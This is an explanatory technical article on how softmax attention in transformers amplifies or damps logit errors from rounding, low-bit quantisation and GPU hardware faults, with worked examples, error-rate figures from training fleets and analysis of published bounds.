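# How softmax attention amplifies numerical errors and passes on hardware faults in transformers

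## How attention is computed and how hardware corrupts it

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The attention step moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens that came before, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into shares that sum to one, and mixes in information from those tokens according to their shares.

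Softmax exponentiates each score, so an error added to a token's score multiplies that token's odds by the exponential of the error. The attention weights still sum to one, which limits the effect of a wrong score. Scores go wrong because computers round numbers at nearly every step, and because chips sometimes miscalculate or corrupt a bit in memory. These hardware errors are rare on any single chip, but companies train models on tens of thousands of chips for months, and several companies now publish error counts.

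### One query through one head

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of learned parameters and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. Queries and keys serve for scoring, while the values carry the information that attention passes on. In a language model, each token's query meets the key of that token and the keys of all earlier ones. The score for key number j is

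sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

where q·kⱼ is the dot product (multiply matching components, then add) and d is the number of components in each vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The score sⱼ is an attention logit, or simply a logit; the scores that a model gives to its vocabulary at the very end are the output logits. All the logits of one query in one head make up a row. Softmax turns the row into attention weights pⱼ, and the head's output o is the weighted sum of the values:

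pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

o = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ

Suppose a query has three keys with logits 1, 0 and 2. The exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 7.389, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The third key has more than half the weight, so it dominates the row. If the three values were the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 24.2. The output is a weighted average of the values, so it must lie between 10 and 30.

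Adding 100 to every logit raises the largest exponential to exp(102), about 2 × 10⁴⁴, but the largest number in the common 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. All three exponentials overflow to infinity (INF), and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN, "not a number". Practical programs avoid this by first subtracting the row's largest logit, m, a method known as stable softmax. The largest logit becomes 0, so no exponential can exceed 1. Here m is 102, and the logits 101, 100 and 102 become −1, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 1, which sum to 1.503, and the weights are again 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The weights stay the same because subtracting m divides both the numerator and the denominator by exp(m).

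The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's vector from before attention. This step is called the residual addition. A feed-forward block, which consists of two or more large matrices with a non-linear function between them, then processes each token separately and adds its output to the vector in the same way. Normalisation steps rescale the vector to a standard size before or after the attention and feed-forward blocks, depending on the model. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into output logits, from which the program picks the next token.

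### Prefill, decoding and the running maximum

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and computes the logits of all the queries in one large matrix product. During decoding, it produces the answer token by token. Each step computes a query only for the newest token, but that query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The program keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. A wrong key in the cache therefore affects the attention row of every later token, whereas a wrong logit affects one row.

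Prefill on N tokens produces up to N² logits per head, or ten billion for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Writing the full table of logits to memory and reading it back is slow. A fused attention kernel (the best known is FlashAttention) is a single program on the graphics processor (GPU) that processes the keys in blocks and never stores the full table. Its result is exact attention up to rounding. However, stable softmax needs the largest logit in each row, which the kernel can't determine until it reaches the last block.

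The kernel gets round this with a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ of exponentials and a running total o of weighted values. For each new block it

1. computes the block's logits and sets m′ to the larger of m and the block's own maximum;
2. multiplies ℓ and o by exp(m − m′), which converts them to the new maximum;
3. adds the block's exponentials exp(sⱼ − m′) to ℓ, and the products exp(sⱼ − m′)vⱼ to o.

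After the last block, the kernel divides o by ℓ. If the first block in the example above holds the logits 1 and 0 and the second holds the logit 2, then after the first block m is 1 and ℓ is 1 + 0.368 = 1.368. The second block raises m to 2, so the kernel multiplies 1.368 by exp(−1) and adds 1, which gives 1.503, the same sum as before.

Keeping the logits out of main memory also keeps them away from memory faults. But the kernel contains operations that plain softmax lacks, and Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FT-Transformer*, which presents a fault-tolerant version of such a kernel, that finding the maximum and rescaling need their own protection. Because m cancels, the weights are still correct if the kernel uses the same wrong m for the entire row, unless m is so far off that the exponentials overflow or all round to zero. If an error changes m by an amount e between two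 blocks, the next rescaling is off by a factor of exp(e), which raises or lowers the weight of all the keys already processed relative to those still to come.

### How the bits of a number divide

Most of this arithmetic uses three number formats. Each stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The value of an ordinary number is ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − offset), where the offset is fixed. The exponent bits set the range and the fraction bits set the precision. An exponent field of all ones represents INF or NaN.

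| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |

Google introduced the bfloat16 number format with the second generation of its AI chip, the TPU, because it had found that neural networks need range more than precision (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). The chip multiplies in bfloat16 and adds up the products in float32. A flipped bit in the fraction, which sets the precision, changes a number by at most half its value, while one in the exponent, which sets the range, can change it by many orders of magnitude.

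### Kinds of fault

A transient fault, also called a soft error, happens once and leaves the device undamaged. Its causes include particle strikes and fluctuations in voltage or temperature. A permanent fault is a lasting defect, such as a wire stuck at 0. An intermittent fault also comes from a defect or from ageing, but appears only under certain conditions, such as a particular temperature or workload. Any of these faults can change a value stored in memory or make a computation give a wrong result from correct inputs.

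Memory is better protected than computation. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data. The most common version corrects one flipped bit and detects two but can't repair them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists the errors that ECC misses: three or more flips together, errors on unprotected communication paths, and everything that goes wrong during computation. So ECC can protect a key stored in the KV cache, but not the multiplication that turns the key into a logit or the exponential that follows. If the key was already wrong when the program stored it, ECC preserves the wrong value.

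Two papers from ByteDance differ on whether protected memory is safe in practice. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters and ruled out memory as the source of their errors. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found one memory fault among eight faulty machines. A single bit of a float32 number changed between when the program saved it and when it read it back. ECC should have corrected the error but neither did so nor reported it, so the ECC itself may have failed. In both collections, most faults were in computation, and some surfaced in attention. Three of Lei and colleagues' eight machines made errors while running FlashAttention. On 13% of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs, FlashAttention was the kernel where an error was first detected.

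A fault can have three outcomes. It is masked if the final output stays the same. It causes silent data corruption if the output is wrong and no error is reported. The third outcome is that the program crashes, or stops because a check has caught the error. Whether a fault counts as masked or silent depends on which output is compared. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a fault as silent corruption if even one token of the model's answer changes. By that measure, a badly wrong logit is masked if the text stays the same, but a test that compares logits would count it as corruption. A crash can also happen in a later operation than the fault. Zheng and colleagues describe a job that stopped because two arrays had mismatched shapes, although the code at that line was correct and the fault had struck in an earlier operation.

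In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and examined some 600 million corrupted values. Only 1.01% were INF or NaN, the values that software checks usually look for. About half were zeros, often because a fault in the control logic had prevented a computation. The rest were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits. Fewer than 40% of these had just one flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. The study used small test programs and permanent faults, so its results may not hold for particle strikes. But they are evidence against treating a single random bit flip, the standard choice in fault-injection experiments, as typical of GPU faults in general.

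### How often it happens

The clearest count comes from ByteDance, where Lei and colleagues ran a detector on training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. That is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure, such as a NaN loss (loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce). The count is probably somewhat low, since the detector applied its checksum tests to only a sample of operations, and other methods found one more case. The rate also changed over time, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second, after the operators had begun removing the faulty GPUs.

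Meta's most recent figures come from a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 unexpected interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption" and traces them to seven hosts. Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused four times as many. The job had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day, so if each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, interruptions in the "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption" category occurred about once every 1.5 million GPU-hours. Meta and ByteDance counted different things, although their rates look close. Meta included NaN errors and counted only events that interrupted the job. Counting only ByteDance's three visible failures gives a rate of one in 12 million GPU-hours.

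Older counts are of the same order of magnitude. Altenbernd and colleagues cite six incidents in 54 days for an earlier Meta run and one every one to two weeks for Google's Gemini models. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) gives a figure of about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors. It gives no time period, so the figure cannot be converted to an hourly rate.

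Other operators also report silent corruption but do not measure it. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD chips, lists it among the new failure modes that engineers had to resolve at scale. Jouppi and colleagues write that a hardware unit in Google's Ironwood chip repeats randomly chosen vector operations in idle moments and compares the results. This check tests the vector unit, the part of the chip suited to softmax, and in production it has kept finding defective chips that every other screening had missed.

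Nearly all the evidence from these fleets points to defective chips rather than cosmic rays. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the same GPU, though the next error took anywhere from seconds to days to appear. Screening new hardware catches only some defects. Of the cases Zheng and colleagues followed, a quarter appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared only after about a year of use. When the engineers replayed the computation that had raised the alarm, the frequency of wrong results ranged from every replay on some GPUs to about once in a hundred million replays.

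## Calculating how much a logit error changes the attention weights

A key's clean weight and the size of the error in its logit are enough to calculate how the error changes the attention row. A short formula gives the key's new weight exactly, as well as the smallest error that lets the key dominate. Below, d is the error in a logit, and D is the number of components in a query or key, which the earlier formula for the logit called d.

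### One wrong logit

Suppose a key has weight p and an error adds d to its logit. The key's exponential grows by a factor of exp(d), while all the other exponentials stay the same. Since this key supplied a share p of the sum, the sum grows by a factor of

r = 1 + p(exp(d) − 1)

Softmax divides each exponential by the new sum, so the key's new weight is

p′ = p·exp(d) / r

and every other weight shrinks by the same factor r. Xiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop the Flip-Flop*, prove this rule as a lemma and use it to save computation. Their method, for language models that fill in many tokens at once and then recheck some of them, runs attention with one logit per rechecked row that it knows to be wrong. It then repairs the weights and the output with the formula instead of running attention again.

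In the earlier example with logits 1, 0 and 2, an error of +3 in the second logit gives r = 1 + 0.090 × 19.1 = 2.72. The second key's weight rises from 0.090 to 0.665, so it now dominates the row. The first key falls from 0.245 to 0.090 and the third from 0.665 to 0.245, and the ratio between those two stays the same. With the values 10, 20 and 30, the output moves from 24.2 to 21.5. In general it moves by

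(p′ − p)(v − u)

where v is the value of the corrupted key and u is the weighted average of all the other values. The error does little harm if v happens to be close to u, even when the key takes over the whole row.

Together, the other keys now have a share of 1 − p′ = (1 − p)/r. Dividing p′ by this cancels r and gives p′/(1 − p′) = exp(d)·p/(1 − p), so an error d multiplies the key's odds by exp(d).

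A positive logit error can raise an attention weight p by up to 1 − p, but a negative error can lower it by at most p. In a row of 1,000 equally weighted keys, a large positive error can replace nearly the entire output with one key's value, whereas a negative error can remove at most that key's contribution, 0.1% of the total weight. A negative error can have a large effect if the key already dominates, because a large enough drop in its logit moves nearly all of its weight to the other keys.

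### The error a key needs to dominate a row

A key dominates when its odds exceed 1, which happens when

d > ln((1 − p)/p)

If n keys share the weight equally, p is 1/n and the threshold is ln(n − 1). That is 6.9 for 1,000 keys and 11.8 for 131,072 keys, a common maximum context length. Doubling the number of keys raises the threshold by only about 0.7.

| Error d | Factor on the odds | New weight among 1,000 equal keys | New weight among 131,072 equal keys |
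|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0000076 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.0011 | 0.0000084 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.0027 | 0.000021 |
| 6.9 | 992 | 0.498 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.957 | 0.144 |

(The weight at 6.9 is just short of half because the exact threshold is 6.907.)

Most real rows are uneven, so it helps to write the threshold in terms of logits. A key with logit s dominates once its error exceeds ln(Σ exp(sᵢ)) − s, where the sum runs over all the other keys. The logarithm of that sum is between 0 and ln(n − 1) larger than the largest of the other logits. The error must therefore at least close the gap to the largest other logit, and it must be larger still when many other logits are close to that one. If one of 1,000 keys has a logit 10 higher than each of the others, it holds 0.957 of the weight, and any other key needs an error of 10.04 to dominate.

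In a fault-free model, each token has less influence as the row gets longer. If all n logits in a row lie between −B and B, no weight can exceed exp(2B)/n. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a related result for whole transformers. Under certain conditions, including parameters that do not grow with the input, changing one input token changes any output by an amount of order 1/n. A hardware fault can have a larger effect because it can push a logit outside the range the model would otherwise produce.

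Dilution makes it harder for a model to pick out one token from a long text, so some researchers multiply the logits by a factor that grows with ln n. Yang and colleagues report that this can help models handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. The factor also multiplies any error already in the logits. If the factor is exactly ln n, an error of about 1 before the multiplication can dominate a row of equal keys of any length.

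### Errors in every logit

Rounding and errors in the query affect all the logits in a row. Only differences between the logit errors can change the weights, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged, just as subtracting the maximum does in stable softmax.

If no logit is off by more than h in either direction, each exponential changes by a factor of at most exp(h), and so does their sum. Each weight therefore stays within a factor of exp(2h) of its clean value, which is 1.02 for h = 0.01, 1.22 for h = 0.1 and 7.4 for h = 1. *SpectrumKV* (Yang, 2026), a paper on sending the KV cache between machines in fewer bits, gives this bound and calls it loose. For a key with a small weight, however, the bound is nearly exact. In the worst case, that key's logit is too high by h and every other logit is too low by h. Adding h to every logit leaves the weights unchanged, so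 this is equivalent to a single error of 2h in that key's logit. Among 1,000 equal keys, errors of 3.45 can therefore be enough for one key to dominate, half the size needed if only one logit were wrong. Ordinary rounding errors are unlikely to line up in exactly this way.

### What softmax amplifies and what it shrinks

For small errors, what matters is the slope of each weight with respect to each logit. The Jacobian is the matrix that holds all these slopes, and for softmax it is

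J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where p is the column of weights and diag(p) is a matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. On the diagonal of J stands each weight's slope with respect to its own logit, p(1 − p). The slope of weight i with respect to another logit j is −pᵢpⱼ, so raising one logit lowers all the other weights. Each row of J sums to zero, which is another way of seeing that a shared error does nothing.

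The slope p(1 − p) peaks at 1/4, when the key has half of the weight, so a single logit error d can never change the key's own weight by more than d/4. The slope is about 0.001 for one of 1,000 equally weighted keys and 0.0099 for a key with a weight of 0.99.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Many papers have assumed that this constant is 1 for softmax, and one reported 1/4. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that it is 1/2, whether both changes are measured by their largest absolute entry, the sum of their absolute entries or their ordinary length. Each column of J has p(1 − p) on the diagonal, and its other entries, all negative, add up to −p(1 − p). The absolute values therefore sum to 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. Because J is symmetric, the same bound holds for its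 rows, and an interpolation inequality extends the result to all the norms between these two cases.

Nair shows that, for the largest-entry and sum norms, softmax reaches the limit of 1/2 at logits ln(n − 1), 0, …, 0. The first key holds exactly half of the weight there, so this is also the domination threshold for n equal keys. A key's weight changes fastest as it passes half of the row's total.

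Whether softmax amplifies a logit error depends on how the effect is measured. The absolute change in the weights is at most half the change in the logits, but an error of d in one key's logit multiplies that key's odds by exp(d), whatever its starting weight. In a row of 1,000 keys with equal logits, an error of 1 in one logit multiplies that key's odds by 2.7 but changes its weight by only 0.0017, because the weight was so small to begin with. If d is well below 1, exp(d) is close to 1 + d, so an error of 0.01 changes the odds by about 1%. The odds grow much faster than linearly only once errors exceed 1 or so. Because a weight can't exceed 1, a further increase in a key's logit has almost no effect on its weight once the key has nearly all the weight in its row.

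Numerical analysts usually compare relative errors, since rounding changes a number by a certain fraction of its size. According to *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025), softmax can make the relative error of the weights up to 2M times that of the logits, where M is the largest absolute value of any logit in the row. If M is 20, a relative error of 0.1% in the logits can become 4% in the weights. This agrees with the exp(2h) bound, since 0.1% of 20 is an absolute error of 0.02, and exp(0.04) is about 1.04. Large logits increase the amplification only because the same relative error is a larger absolute error in a larger logit.

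### From a wrong key to a wrong logit

An error often enters before the logit exists. If a key is off by Δk, then its logit is off by

d = q·Δk / √D

which is at most |q||Δk|/√D, where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The query decides how much of the key's error reaches the logit. Take a head with 128 components, so that √D is 11.3, and suppose one component of a key is too large by 8. A query with 10 in that position turns this into a logit error of 7.1, enough to dominate 1,000 equal keys. A query with 1 there produces an error of 0.7, which merely doubles the odds. With −10, the key's weight falls almost to zero. A single wrong key in the KV cache can thus dominate the rows of some later tokens and have almost no effect on others.

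*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) contains the full derivative of self-attention, which splits into one part for changes in the keys, one for the values and one for the query. For a small error in a single key, and in the notation used here, the attention output o moves by

p(v − o)(q·Δk)/√D

A small error in a key matters only if the key already has some weight, its value differs from the current output, and the error has a component along the query. A large error can matter even if the key had almost no weight, because the exponential can make that weight large.

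One published version of the link between keys and outputs is too optimistic by a factor of two. Pandey, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKVShift*, reuse stored keys and values when an AI agent retrieves an old memory, and need to know how much slightly outdated keys distort the output. Their main result bounds the effect of the keys by

V|q||Δk| / (2√D)

where V is the length of the longest value vector and |Δk| the largest error in any key. The 2 comes from Nair's constant, but that constant applies when the same norm measures both changes. Here one side is the largest logit error and the other is the sum of all the changes in the weights. Two equally weighted keys with small errors of +h and −h are a counterexample to the smaller constant. Each weight changes by about h/2, so the total is h, not h/2. The correct bound is V|q||Δk|/√D, plus the largest error in any value vector. The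 correction leaves their method intact, but anyone who uses the formula as a safety margin should double it.

Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, but attention as a whole has none. The size of the query multiplies any error in a key, and nothing in the formula for attention limits how large a query can be. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, therefore derive a bound that depends on the input. For one head, the ratio of output change to input change near an input X is at most

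‖W‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖B‖ · Jₘₐₓ)

Here W is the matrix that produces the values, P is the table of attention weights, B is the product of the query and key matrices divided by √D, and Jₘₐₓ is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over all rows. Each norm in this formula is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The first term covers changes in the values, and the second covers changes in the logits. The input is squared in the second term because it enters the logits twice, through the query and the keys.

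Budzinskiy and colleagues saw this quadratic growth in an experiment with a small attention layer of ten tokens with ten components each. The relative rounding error in the output grew with the square of the input's magnitude. Real transformers usually normalise each token's vector before attention, which fixes its magnitude and so restores a bound, as both Budzinskiy and colleagues and *How Smooth Is Attention?* point out. But the layer computes its queries and keys after normalisation, so the bound does not cover a fault that corrupts a key.

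### A bound on rounding errors in the whole attention step

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, combines these effects in one theorem about rounding. Let Q, K and V be the matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, S the table of logits, P the table of weights, and A = PV the exact output. Let Ã be the output that the computer actually produces, and ε the largest relative error that rounding can cause in one operation. Then

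‖Ã − A‖ ≤ (c₁ + κ + c₂χ + c₃) · ε · ‖P‖ · ‖V‖₂ + terms of order ε²

κ = Jₘₐₓ‖S‖ / ‖P‖

χ = Jₘₐₓ‖Q‖‖K‖ / (‖P‖√D)

Bars without a subscript now mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and ‖V‖₂ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. Jₘₐₓ is again the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian across all rows, so it is at most 1/2. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the hardware and the kernel.

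| Term | Where the rounding happens | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| c₂χ | Multiplying and adding the components of queries and keys | Large queries and keys, even if the logits come out small |
| κ | Dividing by √D | Large logits |
| c₁ | The exponentials, their sum and the division in softmax | An imprecise softmax kernel |
| c₃ | Adding up the weighted values | An imprecise matrix product |

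The proof bounds the error at each step of the computation in order. Rounding in the matrix product and the division changes the logits by at most ε(‖S‖ + c₂‖Q‖‖K‖/√D). Softmax multiplies this error by at most Jₘₐₓ and adds some rounding error. The final matrix product, with the values, multiplies the accumulated error by at most ‖V‖₂ and adds its own rounding error.

The term χ depends on the sizes of the queries and keys, not on the logits, because a dot product can involve heavy cancellation. For example, products of 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, but each carries a rounding error proportional to its own size. Cancellation can also affect the output. Dividing the bound by ‖A‖ gives the relative error, which is large if the values nearly cancel when attention averages them.

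Only κ and χ contain Jₘₐₓ. If one key holds nearly all the weight in every row, rounding errors in the logits have almost no effect, although the errors covered by c₁ and c₃ remain. But Jₘₐₓ is a maximum over all rows, so a single row in which two keys split most of the weight raises the bound for the whole head.

The theorem is more useful for predicting how rounding errors grow than for predicting their size. Baek does not derive its three constants for any particular kernel. In a test on an attention map with two queries and two keys, an estimate based on the theorem had a correlation of 0.999999 with the measured change in the output. In a test on GPT-2, Baek combined the attention bound with similar bounds for other parts of the model, and the resulting score had an average correlation of only 0.37 with the error in the final hidden state. The theorem also omits terms of order ε², which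 is reasonable for rounding but not for a flipped exponent bit, where the error is large enough to require the exact formula for p′.

### Does concentrated attention amplify errors more?

Yang argues that it does. One of three models that he tested, Qwen2.5-7B, broke down when he stored parts of its KV cache in 4 bits, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B coped. He explains the difference with a lemma about keys whose logits lie close to the largest one in the row. If there are m such keys and no logit is off by more than h, the lemma bounds the relative change in each of their weights by

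exp(2h) − 1 + m(exp(2h) − 1) / (1 + m·exp(−2h))

The printed bound increases with the number of dominant keys, so it can't support his conclusion that fewer dominant keys mean larger relative changes, roughly in proportion to exp(2h)/m. For h = 0.5, the bound is 2.97 with one dominant key, 5.39 with ten and 6.27 with a hundred. The lemma is true, but its bound is weaker than the simple exp(2h) bound from the same paper, which limits the relative change to exp(2h) − 1, or 1.72 for h = 0.5, with any number of keys.

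The exact formula contradicts the conclusion when one key holds nearly all the weight. If a key's weight is 0.99, an error of +1 in its logit raises the weight to 0.996, a relative change of 0.6%. An error of −1 lowers it to 0.973, a relative change of 1.7%. The same error of +1 raises a weight of 0.5 by 46% and a weight of 0.001 by 171%, so the relative change is smallest for the dominant key. The absolute change in the dominant key's weight is far smaller than the change in a weight of 0.5, though larger than the change in a weight of 0.001.

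Yudin and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole row. The norm of the softmax Jacobian is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. In a large vision transformer, this bound exceeded the true norm by only 3.5% on average. The bound is 1/2 when two keys split the weight evenly, and it approaches zero when one key has nearly all the weight or when the weight is spread evenly over a long row. The table applies the bound to three rows of 1,000 keys. In the first two, the remaining keys share 0.01 of the weight equally. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out the weights are, is low when attention is concentrated.

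| Row of 1,000 keys | Entropy | Norm of the Jacobian | Effect of an error of +1 on one of the largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key holds 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.0099 | 0.99 → 0.996 |
| Two keys hold 0.495 each | 0.81 | 0.495 | 0.495 → 0.727 |
| All keys are equal | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.001 → 0.0027 |

Yang's claim is partly right. Attention that concentrates on two competing keys is about 500 times as sensitive, in absolute terms, as attention spread evenly over 1,000. But he is wrong to treat low entropy itself as the cause, because the row with the lowest entropy in the table is only one-fiftieth as sensitive as the row with two competing keys. Errors do matter more in one sense when a row has one dominant key, because an error of −1 in that key's logit raises every other weight by a factor of about 2.7. Those weights still total only 0.027, but the increase could matter if one of them belongs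 to a token that the model needs.

Yang's measurements also suggest that concentrated attention does not fully explain why some models break down. He used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to describe how unevenly each model spreads its attention over the stored tokens. The coefficient was 0.911 for Qwen2.5-7B, which broke down, and 0.917 for Mistral-7B, which did not, so the failing model's attention was no more concentrated. But these figures pool all layers and heads, so they do not measure how often two keys compete within a row.

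Another possibility is that the logit errors themselves were larger in Qwen. Yang found that Qwen's 4-bit keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, as measured by cosine similarity, and took this as a sign that the keys were accurate. But the logit error also depends on the lengths of the key and query, which cosine similarity ignores. Suppose a key has length 100, and its stored copy has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. The difference between them then has length 4.5. For a query of length 30 in a head with 128 components, the logit error can be as large as 12, which is enough for one key to receive most of the weight in a row of 131,072 keys whose logits would otherwise be equal.

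## Judging rounding and quantisation errors in the logits

Rounding adds a small error to every logit in a row. Quantisation adds larger errors because it stores numbers in only 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time. Most language models run almost unchanged with errors of a few tenths in their logits. But 4-bit keys made one widely used model useless, and rounding errors of about 0.3% have ruined training runs.

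### The rounding error of one logit

Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers lie 0.125 apart, so rounding changes a logit by at most 0.0625. For example, 20.06 becomes 20. An error of 0.0625 multiplies the key's odds by exp(0.0625), or about 1.06. Float16 has three more fraction bits, so its errors are an eighth as large and change the odds by at most 0.8%. If one key's logit rounds up and another's rounds down, the ratio between their weights changes by up to the square of these factors.

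| Format | Gap between neighbours from 16 to 32 | Largest rounding error | Factor on the key's odds | Factor on the ratio of two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.0000019 | 0.00000095 | 1.000001 | 1.000002 |
| float16 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 | 1.008 | 1.016 |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1.064 | 1.13 |
| FP8 (8 bits, 3 of them fraction bits) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |

Many kernels avoid this error by keeping the logits in float32 until softmax has finished. But the queries and keys usually have 16 bits or fewer, and their rounding errors carry over into the logit. If a logit of 20 is the sum of 128 equal products, rounding both vectors to bfloat16 typically shifts it by about 0.004, since most of the individual errors cancel. If a single product supplies the whole 20, nothing cancels, and the typical error is about 0.05. So a few very large components make a logit less accurate than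 many moderate ones do.

### Why only the differences count

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeCo-Attention*, work out what happens when every logit has its own error. If dⱼ is the error in logit j, the new weight is

p′ⱼ = pⱼ·exp(dⱼ) / Σᵢ pᵢ·exp(dᵢ) ≈ pⱼ(1 + dⱼ − μ)

where μ = Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ is the average error, weighted by attention. For small errors, the relative change in a weight is thus the key's own error minus the average. Take the earlier row with logits 1, 0 and 2, and give them errors of 5.1, 5 and 5. The average is 5.02, so the first weight rises by about 8% and the other two fall by about 2.5%. Errors of 0.1, 0 and 0 would have had exactly the same effect.

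The approximation fails once the differences approach 1, which can happen with 4-bit formats. He et al. stored the queries and keys of Wan2.2, a video generator, in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with a single fraction bit. Some logits were then off by more than 1 relative to the average, enough to move most of a row's weight to a different key. In the layers most sensitive to low precision, the relative error of the attention output was 30% when only the queries and keys had 4 bits, and 7% when only the attention weights and values did. Their remedy estimates the main part of the rounding error and adds it back to the logits. This cut the error of their complete kernel in these layers from 18.7% to 2.8%.

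Ruiz Williams (2026), in *HeadQ*, turns the same idea into a measure of damage to the whole row. For small errors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and the corrupted weights (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is approximately

½ Σⱼ pⱼ(dⱼ − μ)²

This is half the variance of the logit errors, with each key counting in proportion to its weight.

Much of the error in a stored key can be harmless. The part shared by all keys cancels in softmax, and the part at right angles to the query does not change the logit. Only the remainder affects the weights. Designers of quantisation methods often minimise the mean squared error of the keys, which counts all three parts equally. In tests on six models, Ruiz Williams ranked quantised caches by the variance formula and by mean squared error, then compared both rankings with the measured divergence. On five of the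 models, the rank correlation was above 0.99 for the variance formula and 0.30 to 0.38 for mean squared error. On the sixth, Pythia-160M, the figures were 0.70 and 0.03. The formula did worse there because it assumes small errors, and 3-bit keys often caused a large one by changing which key had the most attention in rows with concentrated weights.

### Ten models with a coarser softmax

In *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) tested how large an error working models can tolerate. They took ten language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and, without changing the parameters, replaced softmax with cruder versions, usually in every head of every layer. They measured the effect as perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among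 seven equally likely tokens.

The main comparison used logits rounded to a grid. In each row, the range from the smallest to the largest logit was divided into 32 intervals, and every logit was moved to the nearest boundary. The intervals were four times as wide at the bottom of the range as at the top. In a row whose logits span 20, this gives errors of up to 0.14 near the maximum and up to 0.57 near the minimum, both larger than the worst bfloat16 error for a logit of 20. Perplexity nevertheless rose by less than 1% in all ten models, from 0.05% in Mistral-7B to 0.82% in Gemma-2-2B, though Gemma's margin of error extends above 1%.

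Rounding each weight to a power of two times the largest weight in its row shifts the logits of all but negligible keys by up to 0.35, and perplexity still rose by less than 1% in nine models and by 1.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. A finer version, with two values for every factor of two, raised perplexity by 0.09% to 0.49% in five models when run inside a FlashAttention-4 kernel. In a separate speed test with 8-bit inputs, it made the attention step 12% faster.

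Where the errors fall matters as much as their size. Zhu and colleagues used 21 intervals in Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared equal intervals with ones that were finer near the maximum. The finer intervals increased the average error over all keys by 28%, because the intervals far from the maximum became coarser, but they reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 72%. The attention-weighted error fell by 29%. The variance formula predicts a decrease, since the keys near the maximum have most of the weight. All ten models did better with finer intervals near the maximum, although the gain in Gemma-2-2B was within the margin of error.

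Removing many of the keys also did little harm to the models' predictions. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the half of each row with the largest logits, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose by 0.13%. It rose by 0.83% when they kept a quarter of the row and by 90% when they kept 1%. But the unequal weights on the remaining keys still matter. In another test, the researchers kept the keys whose logits were above the row's average and compared softmax weights with equal weights, changing one layer at a time. Equal weights made predictions worse in each of the model's 28 layers.

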